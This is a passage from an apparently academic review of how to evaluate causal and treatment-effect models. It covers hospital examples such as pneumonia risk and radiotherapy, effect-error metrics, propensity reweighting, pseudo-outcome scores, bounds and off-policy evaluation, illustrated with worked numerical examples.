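4. Repeat until no intervention within a chosen cost limit separates the remaining candidates.

If the true model was on the list at the start, the procedure never removes it, because its predictions are always right. When the procedure stops, every remaining model makes the same predictions as the true one for every intervention within the limit. Khanzadeh and colleagues call this a certificate. Several different models may remain, but any of them can be used to predict the effects of those interventions.

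This method was tested on 18 networks designed so that one internal unit summarises each digit. The aim was to find which candidate correctly described what each network responded to. Held-out accuracy did not help with this. Networks trained on data where colour always matched size scored 100%. Those trained on data where colour matched size much less often relied more on shape, and they scored 98.7%.

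The procedure needed 13.6 edits per image on average. Choosing edits at random, with the same stopping rule, took about eight times as many. For 15 of the networks, the candidates included the truth on 96% of the images, and all 1,728 runs on those images produced a correct certificate, to within a small tolerance. On the other 4% of images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

The remaining three networks show how the method can fail without warning. In every candidate model, the network used its summary of the pointer digit to choose between left and right. These networks chose without using the summary, so changing it directly had no effect. The procedure only tries interventions for which the candidates predict different results, so it never tried this one, for which they all predicted the same wrong result. When Khanzadeh and colleagues permitted such internal changes and set a higher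 cost limit, 97% of runs ended in a false certificate. Twenty extra interventions chosen at random exposed 69% of these.

This procedure would be harder to use in a hospital. The experimenters could edit the same image repeatedly and see how the same network responded each time, but a doctor sees only one of each patient's potential outcomes. The hospital would have to compare groups of patients, which gives noisier estimates, and only of average effects. It would also have to list the possible confounders well enough for its candidate explanations to include the true one.

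In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) found a similar gap between loss and causal accuracy in small language models. Xun trained six models on data from artificial causal systems, varying the share of interventional examples from none to all. The models reached similar losses, but on test systems where correlation and effect had opposite signs, they got the sign of the effect right in only 20% to 50% of cases. A larger share of interventional examples did not help. The losses are only roughly comparable because each model was trained on a different mix of data.

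The evidence that came with each question mattered more. In a further comparison, models got the sign right in 7 of 50 systems when this evidence was purely observational, and in 41 of 50 when it showed the results of interventions on the variable in question.

### Accurate models in hospitals

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to treat low-risk patients at home with antibiotics and admit high-risk patients to hospital. The most accurate method was a neural network, but the team decided it was not safe to use on patients (Caruana, 2017).

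The reason was that another model, less accurate but easy to read, had learned from the same data that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a conference talk, reports that doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor for pneumonia, but thought the pattern was probably real when the team asked them about it. Because doctors saw these patients as high-risk, they treated them aggressively, often in intensive care. Patients with asthma also tended to seek help sooner.

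So the low predicted risk was accurate for patients who got intensive treatment, but sending them home because of it would have taken that treatment away. The neural network had been trained on the same records, so it could easily have learned the same pattern, and nobody could have found the pattern by inspecting the network. It would have improved the network's score on a held-out test, because the held-out patients with asthma had received intensive treatment too. The team noticed the danger before it harmed patients and used logistic regression instead, a simpler method whose workings people can inspect.

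Van Geloven and colleagues give a more recent example from a model of heart disease risk based on over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For a woman who smokes, has a certain blood pressure and cholesterol ratio, and takes medication to lower her blood pressure, the model predicts an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the prediction to 8%. This is probably because people on the medication had a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk and which the model doesn't include. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that she should stop taking the medication.

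Researchers sometimes recommend models for decisions that the data cannot inform. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies of models that predict how patients fare on a machine that takes over the work of the heart and lungs. Every patient in these studies had received the treatment, yet the main stated aim of 11 studies was to help doctors decide whether to start it. However well such a model predicts outcomes on the machine, its data contain nothing about how the same patients would fare without the machine.

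A hospital cannot always avoid these problems by testing a model again after doctors start using it, as *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows. In its hypothetical example, a hospital has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to reserve the therapy for those likely to live longest. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients needed it most.

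Suppose half the patients have slow-growing tumours, and 70% of them survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with radiotherapy and 30% without it. The new policy withholds radiotherapy from the patients with fast-growing tumours, so overall survival falls from 60% to 50%. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen non-survivor, counting ties as half. Survival falls under the new policy, but the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because the difference in survival between the two groups is larger.

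Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a class of models can do harm while their AUC stays the same or improves. In their simulations, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1. A model can also improve patients' outcomes and lose accuracy because it has helped the patients who were doing worst. A hospital that looked only at the AUC might then abandon a policy that was working.

Good calibration, meaning that predicted risks match actual frequencies, doesn't reliably show that using a model benefits patients either. In the radiotherapy example, a calibration check would at least reveal a problem, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 30% now survive. But a policy that saved lives would also make the old predictions wrong. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after doctors start using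 it, then either it didn't change anyone's treatment or it changed treatment only for patients on whom the treatment has no effect.

These proofs assume that the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic and that the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. They show that accuracy can mislead in this way, but not how often it does in real hospitals. Even so, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI focuses on predictive performance. In the radiotherapy example, a regulator tracking the AUC would have seen it improve while more patients died.

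## Why can a causal model's errors not be added up case by case?

A held-out test of a predictive model computes a loss for each patient and averages them. Scoring a causal model this way is difficult even if the hospital records severity before treatment and knows that nothing else confounds the comparison. Grünbaum and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the change in distribution that an intervention causes, but that explains only part of it.

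### No record contains an effect

Suppose a model predicts an effect for each patient, such as +0.10 if the drug would raise the chance of recovery by 10 percentage points. With τ̂ᵢ for the predicted effect and τᵢ for the true one, the natural score is the effect error:

effect error = √( (1/n) · Σᵢ (τ̂ᵢ − τᵢ)² )

Researchers usually call it PEHE, for "precision in estimating heterogeneous effects". *In Search of Insights, Not Magic Bullets* (Curth and van der Schaar, 2023) calls it an "oracle" metric because nobody can evaluate it in practice.

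Suppose a patient took the drug and recovered, and the model predicted an effect of +0.10 for that patient. If the patient would have recovered without the drug, the true effect was 0 and the squared error is 0.01. If not, the true effect was 1 and the squared error is 0.81. The patient's record is the same in both cases, so the analyst cannot tell which error is correct. Holding out more patients adds more errors that the analyst cannot calculate.

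Holland described two ways around the missing outcome. In the "scientific solution", a researcher assumes that a unit would respond now as it did before. That assumption can be reasonable for laboratory equipment, but nobody can test it directly. In the "statistical solution", the researcher estimates an average effect instead, so there is no error to record for each patient.

### Errors on the wrong patients

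If a model predicts recovery both with and without the drug, the analyst can still score its prediction for the treatment each patient actually received. The error in that prediction is called the factual error. Factual errors can be added up, but the total tests the predictions for each treatment only on patients who received it, and they may differ from the patients who did not.

As before, half of all patients have mild disease, and doctors give the drug to 90% of mild patients and 10% of severe ones. The table compares two models' squared errors in predicting recovery with the drug, leaving out the chance variation that no model can predict.

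| | Mild patients | Severe patients | Average over patients who took the drug | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model D | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.018 | 0.050 |
| Model E | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.030 |

A held-out test favours model D, but model E better predicts what happens if everyone takes the drug. Johansson, Shalit and colleagues (2020) note in *Generalization Bounds and Representation Learning for Estimation of Potential Outcomes* that the model with the lowest factual error can be arbitrarily different from the best model for the whole population. Unless doctors assigned the drug at random, the analyst has to reweight the records, which requires knowing or estimating each patient's probability of receiving the drug.

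### Accurate outcomes, inaccurate effects

Even when treatment is randomly assigned, the model that predicts outcomes best may not predict effects best. Suppose the true chance of recovery is 0.60 with the drug and 0.50 without it, so the effect is 0.10. One model predicts 0.63 and 0.47, which implies an effect of 0.16. Another predicts 0.70 and 0.60, which are both further off but imply the correct effect of 0.10. This example follows a more general one by Curth and van der Schaar.

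If half the patients take the drug, the expected squared error on held-out outcomes is 0.2459 for the first model and 0.2550 for the second. Selecting the model with the lower held-out error therefore favors the first, which has the wrong effect, and a larger test set makes that mistake more likely.

Let e₁ and e₀ be a model's errors in predicting the outcome with and without the drug. The squared error of the effect is

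(e₁ − e₀)² = e₁² + e₀² − 2e₁e₀

The factual score adds up squared errors like e₁² and e₀², but it leaves out the product e₁e₀, which also affects the error in the estimated effect. The first model's errors are +0.03 and −0.03, so subtracting one prediction from the other gives an effect that is off by 0.06. The second model's errors are both +0.10, so they cancel.

Schuler, Tibshirani and colleagues (2018) point out in *A comparison of methods for model selection when estimating individual treatment effects* that a perfect model of both potential outcomes is also a perfect model of the effect. The conflict between predicting outcomes well and predicting the effect well arises among imperfect models, which are the ones analysts have to choose between. Some methods predict only the effect and neither outcome, so their factual error cannot be computed.

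Without the right score, researchers can end up choosing a much worse model. Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, compared several ways of choosing models on four benchmark data sets. When they chose using the benchmarks' true answers, most methods matched or beat the best published results. When they used the criteria available in practice, the chosen models did significantly worse. How they chose settings mattered more than which estimation method they used.

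### One intervention, one prediction

If the hospital only wants the ATE, it doesn't need an accurate estimate of each patient's effect, because errors for different patients can cancel. *Estimating individual treatment effect* (Shalit, Johansson and Sontag, 2016) gives an example using data on 747 children from a study of home visits, with simulated test scores so that the true effects were known. Among children whose outcome under one treatment was already in the data, a pair of linear regressions had an error of 2.4 in individual effects, against 0.71 for a neural network. But the regressions had a smaller error in the ATE, 0.14 against 0.25. So even if the hospital knew every patient's true effect, it could not calculate the error in the ATE from the sum of squared individual errors.

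The ATE is also a single number, and p(y | do(x)) for a yes-or-no outcome is a single number for each x. Suppose the hospital gives the drug to 10,000 patients regardless of severity, and 56% recover. Model A from the earlier example predicted 80%, model B 60% and model C 56%. The analyst can compute a squared error for each patient, but if p is a model's prediction and r is the observed recovery rate, the average is always

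(1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − p)² = r(1 − r) + (p − r)²

Only the last term depends on the model, so the 10,000 errors amount to one comparison, between p and r. The comparison is precise, because sampling error in r is only about one percentage point, and it is strong evidence against models A and B. But it doesn't show how well model C would predict the effect of a different drug.

To estimate how often a model is right about interventions in general, the analyst needs a sample of interventions. Suppose the loss is 1 if a prediction misses by more than an agreed margin and 0 otherwise. With 20 interventions drawn independently from a stated distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives an interval of ±30 percentage points for the model's error rate. Few hospitals could run 20 such experiments, and those they did run would hardly be a random sample.

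A more detailed model allows more tests per experiment. If it makes separate predictions for mild and severe disease, the hospital can check both. If it predicts each patient's outcome under the drug from characteristics such as age and blood pressure, the hospital can run an ordinary held-out test on patients who received the drug by intervention. The guarantee then covers that intervention in that population.

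### When one person's treatment affects another

Adding up individual predictions can also fail when every prediction is correct. Suppose 10% of a town's residents are vaccinated. The risk of infection this winter is 20% for a vaccinated resident and 40% for an unvaccinated one, and vaccinating one more person lowers that person's risk by 20 percentage points. A model that predicts all of this correctly has no error for any individual.

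Now the town considers vaccinating everyone. The disease would then hardly spread, and 2% of residents would catch it, compared with 45% if nobody had the vaccine. The effect of the policy is −43 percentage points, while the average of the individual predictions is −20.

Vaccinating one person also protects others, so a resident's outcome can depend on who else in the town is vaccinated. In a town of n people there are 2ⁿ ways to decide who gets the vaccine, and each resident could have a different outcome under each of them. Y(1), a resident's outcome if vaccinated, therefore no longer refers to a single outcome. Testing a vaccination policy also takes more than one town, because all the residents of a town share the same epidemic.

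### Can outcome errors limit effect errors?

Although factual errors are not effect errors, they can put a ceiling on them under certain assumptions. Shalit and colleagues derived such a bound, which they believed to be the first of its kind for individual-level effects. The argument has three steps:

1. For any two numbers, (a − b)² ≤ 2a² + 2b². The squared effect error is therefore at most twice the sum of the squared errors of the two outcome predictions, averaged over all patients. For the model that predicted 0.63 and 0.47, this limit is exact: 0.06² = 2 × (0.03² + 0.03²). For the one that predicted 0.70 and 0.60, the limit is 0.04 and the truth is 0.
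2. Each of these averages has a part that the records reveal, from patients who received the treatment in question, and a part that they don't, from patients who received the other one. Shalit and colleagues describe the hidden part as the loss in a "topsy-turvy" world where doctors prescribe the opposite of what they really prescribe.
3. The hidden part can exceed the visible part only if the two groups of patients differ, and only as far as the model's loss depends on those differences.

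In simplified form, the result is

(effect error)² ≤ 2 · (F₁ + F₀ + B · dist − noise)

F₁ and F₀ are the mean squared errors among patients with and without the drug. The noise term accounts for chance variation in outcomes, which the effect error doesn't include. The distance, dist, is the largest difference between the two groups' averages for any function in a chosen family. B is a constant large enough that the model's loss, divided by B, belongs to that family. In a randomised trial the distance is 0.

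For model D, the average loss is 0.018 among patients who took the drug and 0.082 among those who didn't. If the family is all functions with values between 0 and 1, the distance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An analyst who knows that the loss never exceeds 0.09 can set B to 0.09 and calculate an upper limit of 0.018 + 0.09 × 0.8 = 0.090 for the hidden 0.082. An analyst who knows only that the loss can't exceed 1 gets a useless limit of 0.018 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.818.

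Shalit and colleagues could not compute B for most such distances. Instead, they used the bound to design a training method that penalizes a neural network when its internal representations of the two groups differ. In the simulations with the 747 children, this lowered the effect error on new children from 0.95 to 0.76. The bound is a good reason to try the method, but a hospital can't use it to get an error figure for a finished model.

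The bound also assumes overlap and no unmeasured confounding, and it can be badly wrong when there is unmeasured confounding. In the records that don't include severity, model A predicts outcomes as well as possible, and the two groups can't differ in recorded characteristics because there are none. An analyst who trusted the bound would conclude that model A's effect error is about 0, but the error is 0.48 if model C is true.

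Later bounds relax some of these requirements. The bound from Johansson and colleagues allows reweighting and doesn't require overlap, but it assumes that the loss can't change too abruptly between kinds of patients. Estimating it from observational records still requires assuming that there is no unmeasured confounding.

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2024), in *Generalization Bounds for Causal Regression*, instead measure how far treatment decisions were from those in a randomised trial. With the best choice of a tuning constant, their basic bound becomes

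(loss over all patients) ≤ (loss among those treated) + √(Δ · V)

where V is the variance of the loss over all patients and Δ is the average of (propensity / share treated − 1)². In the drug example, the ratio of propensity to share treated is 1.8 for mild patients and 0.2 for severe ones, so Δ = 0.64. For model D, V = 0.0016. The limit is 0.018 + 0.032 = 0.050, which is exactly model D's true loss.

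The propensities here may depend on unrecorded characteristics, so the bound holds even with hidden confounding. But nobody then knows Δ, so Csillag and colleagues replace it with a ceiling that analysts can estimate from the records. In this example the ceiling is 2.72, which raises the limit to 0.084. V is also unknown, because it includes patients who never took the drug. If the analyst knows only that the loss lies between 0 and 1, V could be as high as 0.25, and the limit rises to about 0.84.

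On partly simulated data, Csillag and colleagues' basic bound came close to the true loss, while the earlier bound by Johansson and colleagues was several orders of magnitude larger. Csillag and colleagues also compared models on real records of people with Parkinson's disease, assuming a value for V well above what they saw in the observed data. Random forests had looked better than gradient boosting, another tree-based method, but adding the bound made this advantage unclear. Both methods still beat linear models. The comparison is useful but depends on the assumed V.

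Without assumptions, the remaining gap can be wide. *Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) limits the distance between the observational and interventional distributions of an outcome to 1 minus the probability of the treatment. If half the patients take the drug, the recovery rate under the intervention could therefore differ from the observed rate by up to 50 percentage points. *Integral Probability Boundaries* (2026), which proposes a sharper alternative, points out that distance-based bounds are also loose for functions whose average is close to 0 or 1. This is a problem for validation because a good model's average loss is close to 0.

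### Are individual counterfactuals needed?

The statistician Philip Dawid thinks that researchers create the problem of the missing outcome themselves. In *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000), he argued that counterfactuals are unnecessary for inferring a treatment's likely effects, and potentially misleading, because researchers cannot use any data to check their assumptions about them.

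Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, illustrates the alternative with someone deciding whether to take aspirin for a headache. This person needs one probability distribution for how long the headache will last with aspirin and another for how long it will last without. They can then choose the option whose distribution they prefer. The choice doesn't depend on how the two durations would be related in the same person.

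Suppose 60% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it. The drug might help 10% of patients and harm nobody, or it might help 50% and harm 40%. A trial of any size would give the same two recovery rates in both cases. Someone who cares only about how many patients recover would also make the same decision in both cases, so a model built to inform that decision doesn't need to include which one is true.

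Höltgen and Williamson report that Donald Rubin and James Robins, replying to Dawid in 2000, defended counterfactuals as useful without disputing their conceptual problems. Robins argued that difficult problems, such as observational studies, require counterfactuals or something logically equivalent. Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, considers Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with causal graphs. Dawid's argument seems right for questions about policies, since an experiment can check each interventional distribution without observing two outcomes for the same patient.

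Dawid's approach does not need the missing label. However, the patients who took the drug may still not represent everyone, so Dawid still requires an assumption equivalent to no unmeasured confounding before using observational records. Two wrong predictions, such as 0.70 and 0.60 when both are too high, can also still differ by the right amount, although an experiment that checks each one separately would reveal the errors. Each intervention still provides only one distribution to test.

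Interference, where one person's treatment affects another's outcome, is also a problem. Dawid's main analysis assumes that a person's outcome depends only on their own treatment, and he notes that this excludes cases like vaccination. Höltgen and Williamson make the same assumption, but mention that a model could take everyone's treatments as input. Such a model could predict the infection rate in a fully vaccinated town, and each such town would provide one test of the model.

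## Can held-out observational data be reweighted to score causal predictions?

Suppose model C is true and the hospital recorded severity before treatment. Among held-out patients who took the drug, 80% recovered. For these patients, a prediction of 0.80 has an expected squared error of 0.160, against 0.218 for a prediction of 0.56, which is the true recovery rate if everyone takes the drug. The prediction of 0.80 scores better because 90% of the patients who took the drug have mild disease.

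An analyst who knows how often doctors give the drug to each kind of patient can undo this imbalance. Of 1,000 patients, 450 with mild disease and 50 with severe disease take the drug. The analyst weights each of them by one over the propensity, so a mild patient counts as 1/0.9 = 1.11 patients and a severe one as 1/0.1 = 10. The 450 mild patients and the 50 severe ones each count as 500, as in the whole population. With these weights, the expected squared error is 0.304 for the prediction of 0.80 and 0.246 for the prediction of 0.56.

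### Why the weighted sum is valid

Let aᵢ be 1 if patient i took the drug and 0 otherwise. Let e(x) be the propensity and f(x) the predicted chance of recovery with the drug. The weighted error is

(1/n) · Σᵢ aᵢ · (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² / e(xᵢ)

Among patients with the same characteristics x, a share e(x) took the drug, and the others contribute zero. If there is no unmeasured confounding, the patients who took it have the same average loss as the whole group would have had on the drug. The group's expected contribution is therefore e(x) times that average loss, divided by e(x), so the propensity cancels. Averaging over all groups gives the risk if everyone takes the drug.

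So each term again has the right expected value, and linearity of expectation justifies summing the terms, as it does for a predictive model. Overlap is necessary because the weights are undefined when the propensity is zero.

The same reasoning works for patients without the drug, with weights of 1/(1 − e(x)). Adding the two sums gives the weighted factual error, which Schuler and colleagues write as

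(1/n) · Σᵢ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ, aᵢ))² / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

where p(aᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability of the treatment that patient i actually received. It estimates the risk if everyone takes the drug plus the risk if nobody does.

Reweighting corrects for testing on the wrong patients, but a model that predicts outcomes well can still predict effects badly. In a trial that gives the drug to half the patients, every weight is 2, so weighting can't change how the models rank.

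### Replacing the missing effect

To score predicted effects directly, the analyst needs something to compare them with. A pseudo-outcome is a number computed from a patient's record whose average, among patients with the same characteristics, equals their treatment effect. The simplest one is

aᵢyᵢ / e(xᵢ) − (1 − aᵢ)yᵢ / (1 − e(xᵢ))

A severely ill patient who took the drug and recovered gets a value of 1/0.1 = +10. One who recovered without it gets −1/0.9 = −1.11, and anyone who didn't recover gets 0. The nonzero values are impossible as effects on a single person, since a drug can't change the chance of recovery by more than 100 percentage points. But the average of all the values is the true effect. Among severely ill patients, 2.6% take the drug and recover, and 30.6% recover without it, so the average is 0.026 × 10 − 0.306 × 1.11 = −0.08.

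The analyst can now compute the mean squared difference between the pseudo-outcomes and a model's predicted effects. Saito and Yasui (2019), in *Counterfactual Cross-Validation*, prove that

E[score] = (effect error)² + (a term that is the same for every model)

The extra term measures how widely the pseudo-outcomes scatter around the true effects. In the drug example it is 6.66, so a model that correctly predicts −0.08 for everyone has an expected score of 6.66. A model that predicts +0.40 for everyone has an expected score of 6.89. The difference of 0.23 equals the difference between their true squared errors, so the ranking is right. But nobody could tell from a score of 6.66 that the first model is perfect. In the simulations by Schuler and colleagues, all the scores that targeted effects overestimated the true error.

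A better pseudo-outcome reduces the scatter. Let μ̃₁(x) and μ̃₀(x) be estimated recovery rates with and without the drug, and ẽ(x) the estimated propensity. These estimates come from helper models, which the analyst fits on held-out data that the candidate models haven't used. The doubly robust pseudo-outcome is

ψᵢ = μ̃₁(xᵢ) − μ̃₀(xᵢ) + aᵢ(yᵢ − μ̃₁(xᵢ)) / ẽ(xᵢ) − (1 − aᵢ)(yᵢ − μ̃₀(xᵢ)) / (1 − ẽ(xᵢ))

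A doubly robust estimate starts from an estimated effect and adds a correction for how far the patient's outcome was from the estimated recovery rate. If the estimated recovery rates are right, the corrections average to zero, even if the propensities are wrong. If the propensities are right, the corrections average to exactly the error in the estimated effect, so only one of the two has to be right. With both right, the extra term in the drug example falls from 6.66 to 1.44. With 1,000 held-out patients, the standard error of the 0.23 difference between the two models falls from about 0.08 to 0.04.

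The R-loss avoids dividing by the propensity altogether. With m̃(x) for the estimated recovery rate among patients with characteristics x, whatever their treatment, and τ̂(x) for the model's predicted effect, it is

(1/n) · Σᵢ [ (yᵢ − m̃(xᵢ)) − (aᵢ − ẽ(xᵢ)) · τ̂(xᵢ) ]²

Among severely ill patients, 33.2% recover overall and 10% took the drug. A drug effect of −0.08 accounts for the recovery rates of both those who took it and those who didn't. Those who took it recover 7.2 points less often than the overall rate, which matches (1 − 0.1) × (−0.08) = −0.072. Those who didn't take it recover 0.8 points more often than the overall rate, which matches (0 − 0.1) × (−0.08) = 0.008.

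The R-loss is more stable than scores that divide by small propensities, but it doesn't count all patients equally. It weights an error in a predicted effect by e(x) · (1 − e(x)), which is 0.25 for patients whom doctors treat half the time and about 0.01 for those treated 1% of the time. A model can therefore have a good R-loss and still be badly wrong about patients who almost never get the drug, and a new policy may affect those patients most.

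Finally, the analyst can fit a new effect model τ̃ on the held-out data and treat its predictions as the truth:

(1/n) · Σᵢ (τ̃(xᵢ) − τ̂(xᵢ))²

Researchers call this a plug-in score. It is circular, because finding a good effect model in this way requires already having one.

### Correcting a plug-in score

How wrong a plug-in score can be follows from some algebra. For any patient,

(τ − τ̂)² = (τ̃ − τ̂)² + 2(τ̃ − τ̂)(τ − τ̃) + (τ − τ̃)²

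The left side is the true squared error, and the first term on the right is the plug-in score. The middle term contains τ − τ̃, the error in the plug-in model. The analyst doesn't know this error, but the corrections in the doubly robust pseudo-outcome estimate it, so ψ − τ̃ can replace it. Adding the middle term is called an influence-function correction. Alaa and van der Schaar proposed one in 2019, and *Trustworthy assessment of heterogeneous treatment effect estimator via analysis of relative error* (Gao, 2024) derives a more precise one.

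Suppose the true effect is −0.08, the plug-in model estimates 0, and a candidate predicts +0.40. The plug-in score is 0.16 and the true squared error is 0.2304. The correction adds 2 × (0 − 0.40) × (−0.08) = 0.064, which brings the score to 0.224. The remaining gap of 0.0064 is the last term in the equation, the square of the plug-in model's error.

For a perfect candidate, the same calculation gives an estimated squared error of −0.0064, which is impossible. Gao found such negative estimates when the helper models were inaccurate. But the gap doesn't depend on the candidate, so it disappears when the analyst subtracts one candidate's score from another's: 0.224 − (−0.0064) = 0.2304. Gao therefore recommends estimating the difference directly and calls it the relative error:

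relative error = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ τ̂₁(xᵢ)² − τ̂₂(xᵢ)² − 2(τ̂₁(xᵢ) − τ̂₂(xᵢ)) · ψᵢ ]

The unknown effect enters this formula only through ψ and never as a square. If the propensities are known, the estimate is unbiased even when the estimated recovery rates are wrong. Its confidence interval narrows as the two models' predictions become more similar. If the interval includes zero, the analyst cannot conclude that either model is better.

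Gao tested this on 4,802 pregnancy records with simulated treatments and outcomes. He fitted one effect model with a linear method and another with a tree-based method on 2,802 records, then compared them on the other 2,000. When the helper models underfitted the data, 90% intervals for each effect model's own error almost never contained the true value, while the intervals for the relative error remained reliable. The relative error also identified the better model most often in all four types of simulation.

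### Congeniality bias

Suppose a drug raises the probability of recovery by 0.20 in patients with mild disease and has no effect in patients with severe disease, and there are equal numbers of each. An analyst uses a plug-in model that can represent only a single effect for everyone, so it estimates 0.10. A candidate model with the same limitation also predicts 0.10 for everyone, which is wrong for every patient, but it gets a perfect score of 0. A candidate that correctly predicts 0.20 for mild disease and 0 for severe disease gets a worse score of 0.01.

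Scores tend to favour models built in the same way as the score, which Curth and van der Schaar call congeniality bias. To measure it, they looked at cases where the top-scoring model was not the best of ten candidates and recorded what kind of model it was. Several plug-in scores clearly favoured models of their own type, most of all when a single regression predicted outcomes under both treatments. Scores based on pseudo-outcomes showed less of this bias.

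Scores that used linear regression for the helper models also mostly favoured linear candidates, and scores that used boosted trees favoured boosted trees. The exception was pseudo-outcome scores that used linear regression, which more often favoured the tree-based models. An analyst who uses the same algorithm for the helper models and some of the candidates should therefore be wary when one of those candidates scores best.

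### Comparing the scores

Schuler and colleagues compared seven scores in 16 simulations, each repeated 100 times with 1,000 cases for fitting, 1,000 for choosing a model and 1,000 for measuring the chosen model's true error. The R-loss did best overall. It picked the model with the lowest effect error, or tied for it, in six of the eight simulations with random treatment, but in only three of the eight where treatment wasn't random. In one of the other five nonrandom simulations, the models it chose had a mean squared effect error of 1.986, against 0.020 for those chosen by ordinary factual error.

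Weighting the factual error by propensity made little difference in these simulations. It led to slightly better choices in four of the eight with non-random treatment and slightly worse ones in the other four. Curth and van der Schaar also found that weighted and unweighted factual error performed identically. They suggest this may be because none of their candidates adjusted for differences between the treatment groups. In the drug example, weighting reverses the ranking because one candidate gives the observational answer and the other gives the interventional one. If all the candidates are about equally weak on underrepresented patients, weighting may change their ranking very little.

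Curth and van der Schaar used real patient characteristics with simulated treatments and outcomes, and varied how complex the effects were, whether there was confounding, and whether the candidate models could represent the truth. No score was best in every setting, but pseudo-outcome scores did best overall. They often beat factual error even without confounding, and even when all the candidates were models that factual error can score. The models selected by pseudo-outcome scores predicted effects better but outcomes worse, so the two goals do conflict in practice.

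*Empirical Analysis of Model Selection for Heterogeneous Causal Effect Estimation* (Mahajan, Mitliagkas and colleagues, 2022) is the largest of these comparisons. It tested 34 scores on 78 data sets, with 415 candidate models for each. Unlike the earlier studies, it used automated search to tune the helper models. The table shows how much larger the chosen model's mean squared effect error was than the best candidate's. The LaLonde data concern job training, and the Twins data are birth records.

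| Score | 75 simulated data sets | LaLonde CPS | LaLonde PSID | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, separate outcome models | 56% | 16% | 42% | 31% |
| Plug-in, single outcome model | 95% | 90% | 74% | 29% |
| Doubly robust, separate outcome models | 56% | 16% | 41% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, single outcome model | 93% | 85% | 73% | 35% |
| Simple propensity-weighted pseudo-outcome | 321% | 25% | 32% | 37% |
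| R-loss | 400% | 83% | 67% | 60% |

The doubly robust score did no better than the plug-in score with the same helper models. Fitting a separate outcome model for each treatment, instead of a single one for both, made a much bigger difference. The R-loss and Alaa and van der Schaar's influence-function score both did poorly. On the 75 simulated data sets, the influence-function score's average excess error was over 1,400 times the best candidate's error. The standard error was almost as large, so a few very bad choices probably account for most of the excess.

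Mahajan and colleagues also tried choosing in two stages. They grouped the candidates by type, picked the best in each group with a score suited to that type, and then compared the group winners. This did significantly better than a single stage in about 29% of cases and never significantly worse. Even so, on the simulated data sets, the candidate selected with the doubly robust score had 56% more error than the best candidate.

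No score was clearly best across these studies. The R-loss came first in one and near the bottom in another, and plug-in scores went from worst to joint best once their helper models were well tuned. Machlanski and colleagues add that a score aimed at the right quantity may rank the candidates better overall without being more likely to pick the best one. An analyst could reasonably use several scores with differently built helper models, and put little trust in the winner if it changes from score to score.

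### Choosing with a known error rate

More recent work tries to control how often the choice is wrong. Gao's intervals are valid only if the estimated propensities and recovery rates both approach the truth as the data grow. The recovery rates are less reliable, because the analyst estimates them from patients who had one treatment and applies them to patients who had the other. *A Relative Error-Based Evaluation Framework of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains the helper models so that the intervals stay valid even if the estimated recovery rates are wrong, as long as the propensity model is right.

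The method was tested on data from 747 children in the home-visit study and on the Twins data. Intervals meant to contain the true relative error 90% of the time did so 96% of the time on the home-visit data and 94% of the time on the Twins data. The method identified the better of two models in 80% and 94% of runs, respectively, counting a run as a failure if the interval included zero.

These results depend on a setting that controls how strongly the training balances the characteristics of the two treatment groups. Across the values Guo and colleagues tried, the success rate ranged from 50% to 80% on the children's data and from 38% to 94% on the Twins data. A hospital couldn't use the success rate to choose the setting, because it would need to know the true effects to calculate that rate.

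Comparing many candidates in pairs makes it more likely that some result will be misleading by chance. Guo and Gao (2026), in *Trustworthy Selection of Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Estimators*, instead return a set of models that contains the best candidate with a chosen probability. For each candidate, they average its relative errors against all the others, giving the most weight to those that seem to outperform it most clearly. If the average is too high to be due to chance, they drop the candidate. They estimate the weights and the helper models on different parts of the data because they found that using the same data for both made the method drop the best model too often.

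They tested it on three benchmarks with seven deliberately similar models and an allowed error rate of 10%. The set left out the best model in 2% to 4% of runs. On average, it included 0.5 to 0.8 inferior models, compared with 0.9 to 1.1 for a simpler version without the weighting. If a hospital can't tell from its data which of two models is better, reporting both is more honest than picking one.

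### Evaluating a treatment rule

A hospital may care less about the exact size of an effect than about how many patients would recover under a new rule for prescribing the drug. Estimating this from data collected under a different rule is called off-policy evaluation. If d(x) is the treatment that the rule assigns to a patient with characteristics x, the estimate is

(1/n) · Σᵢ yᵢ · 1[aᵢ = d(xᵢ)] / p(aᵢ | xᵢ)

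The factor 1[aᵢ = d(xᵢ)] is 1 if patient i received the treatment that the rule d prescribes and 0 otherwise. So the analyst keeps only the patients whose treatment matched the rule and weights them to represent all the patients.

If model C is true, 60% of patients would recover under either of two rules: give the drug only to mild cases, or only to severe ones. But doctors already give it mostly to mild cases, so 900 of 1,000 records match the first rule and only 100 match the second. The standard error of the estimated recovery rate is about 1.8 percentage points for the first rule and 7.5 for the second. Rules that differ a lot from current practice are the hardest to evaluate, even though they may be the ones the hospital most wants to know about.

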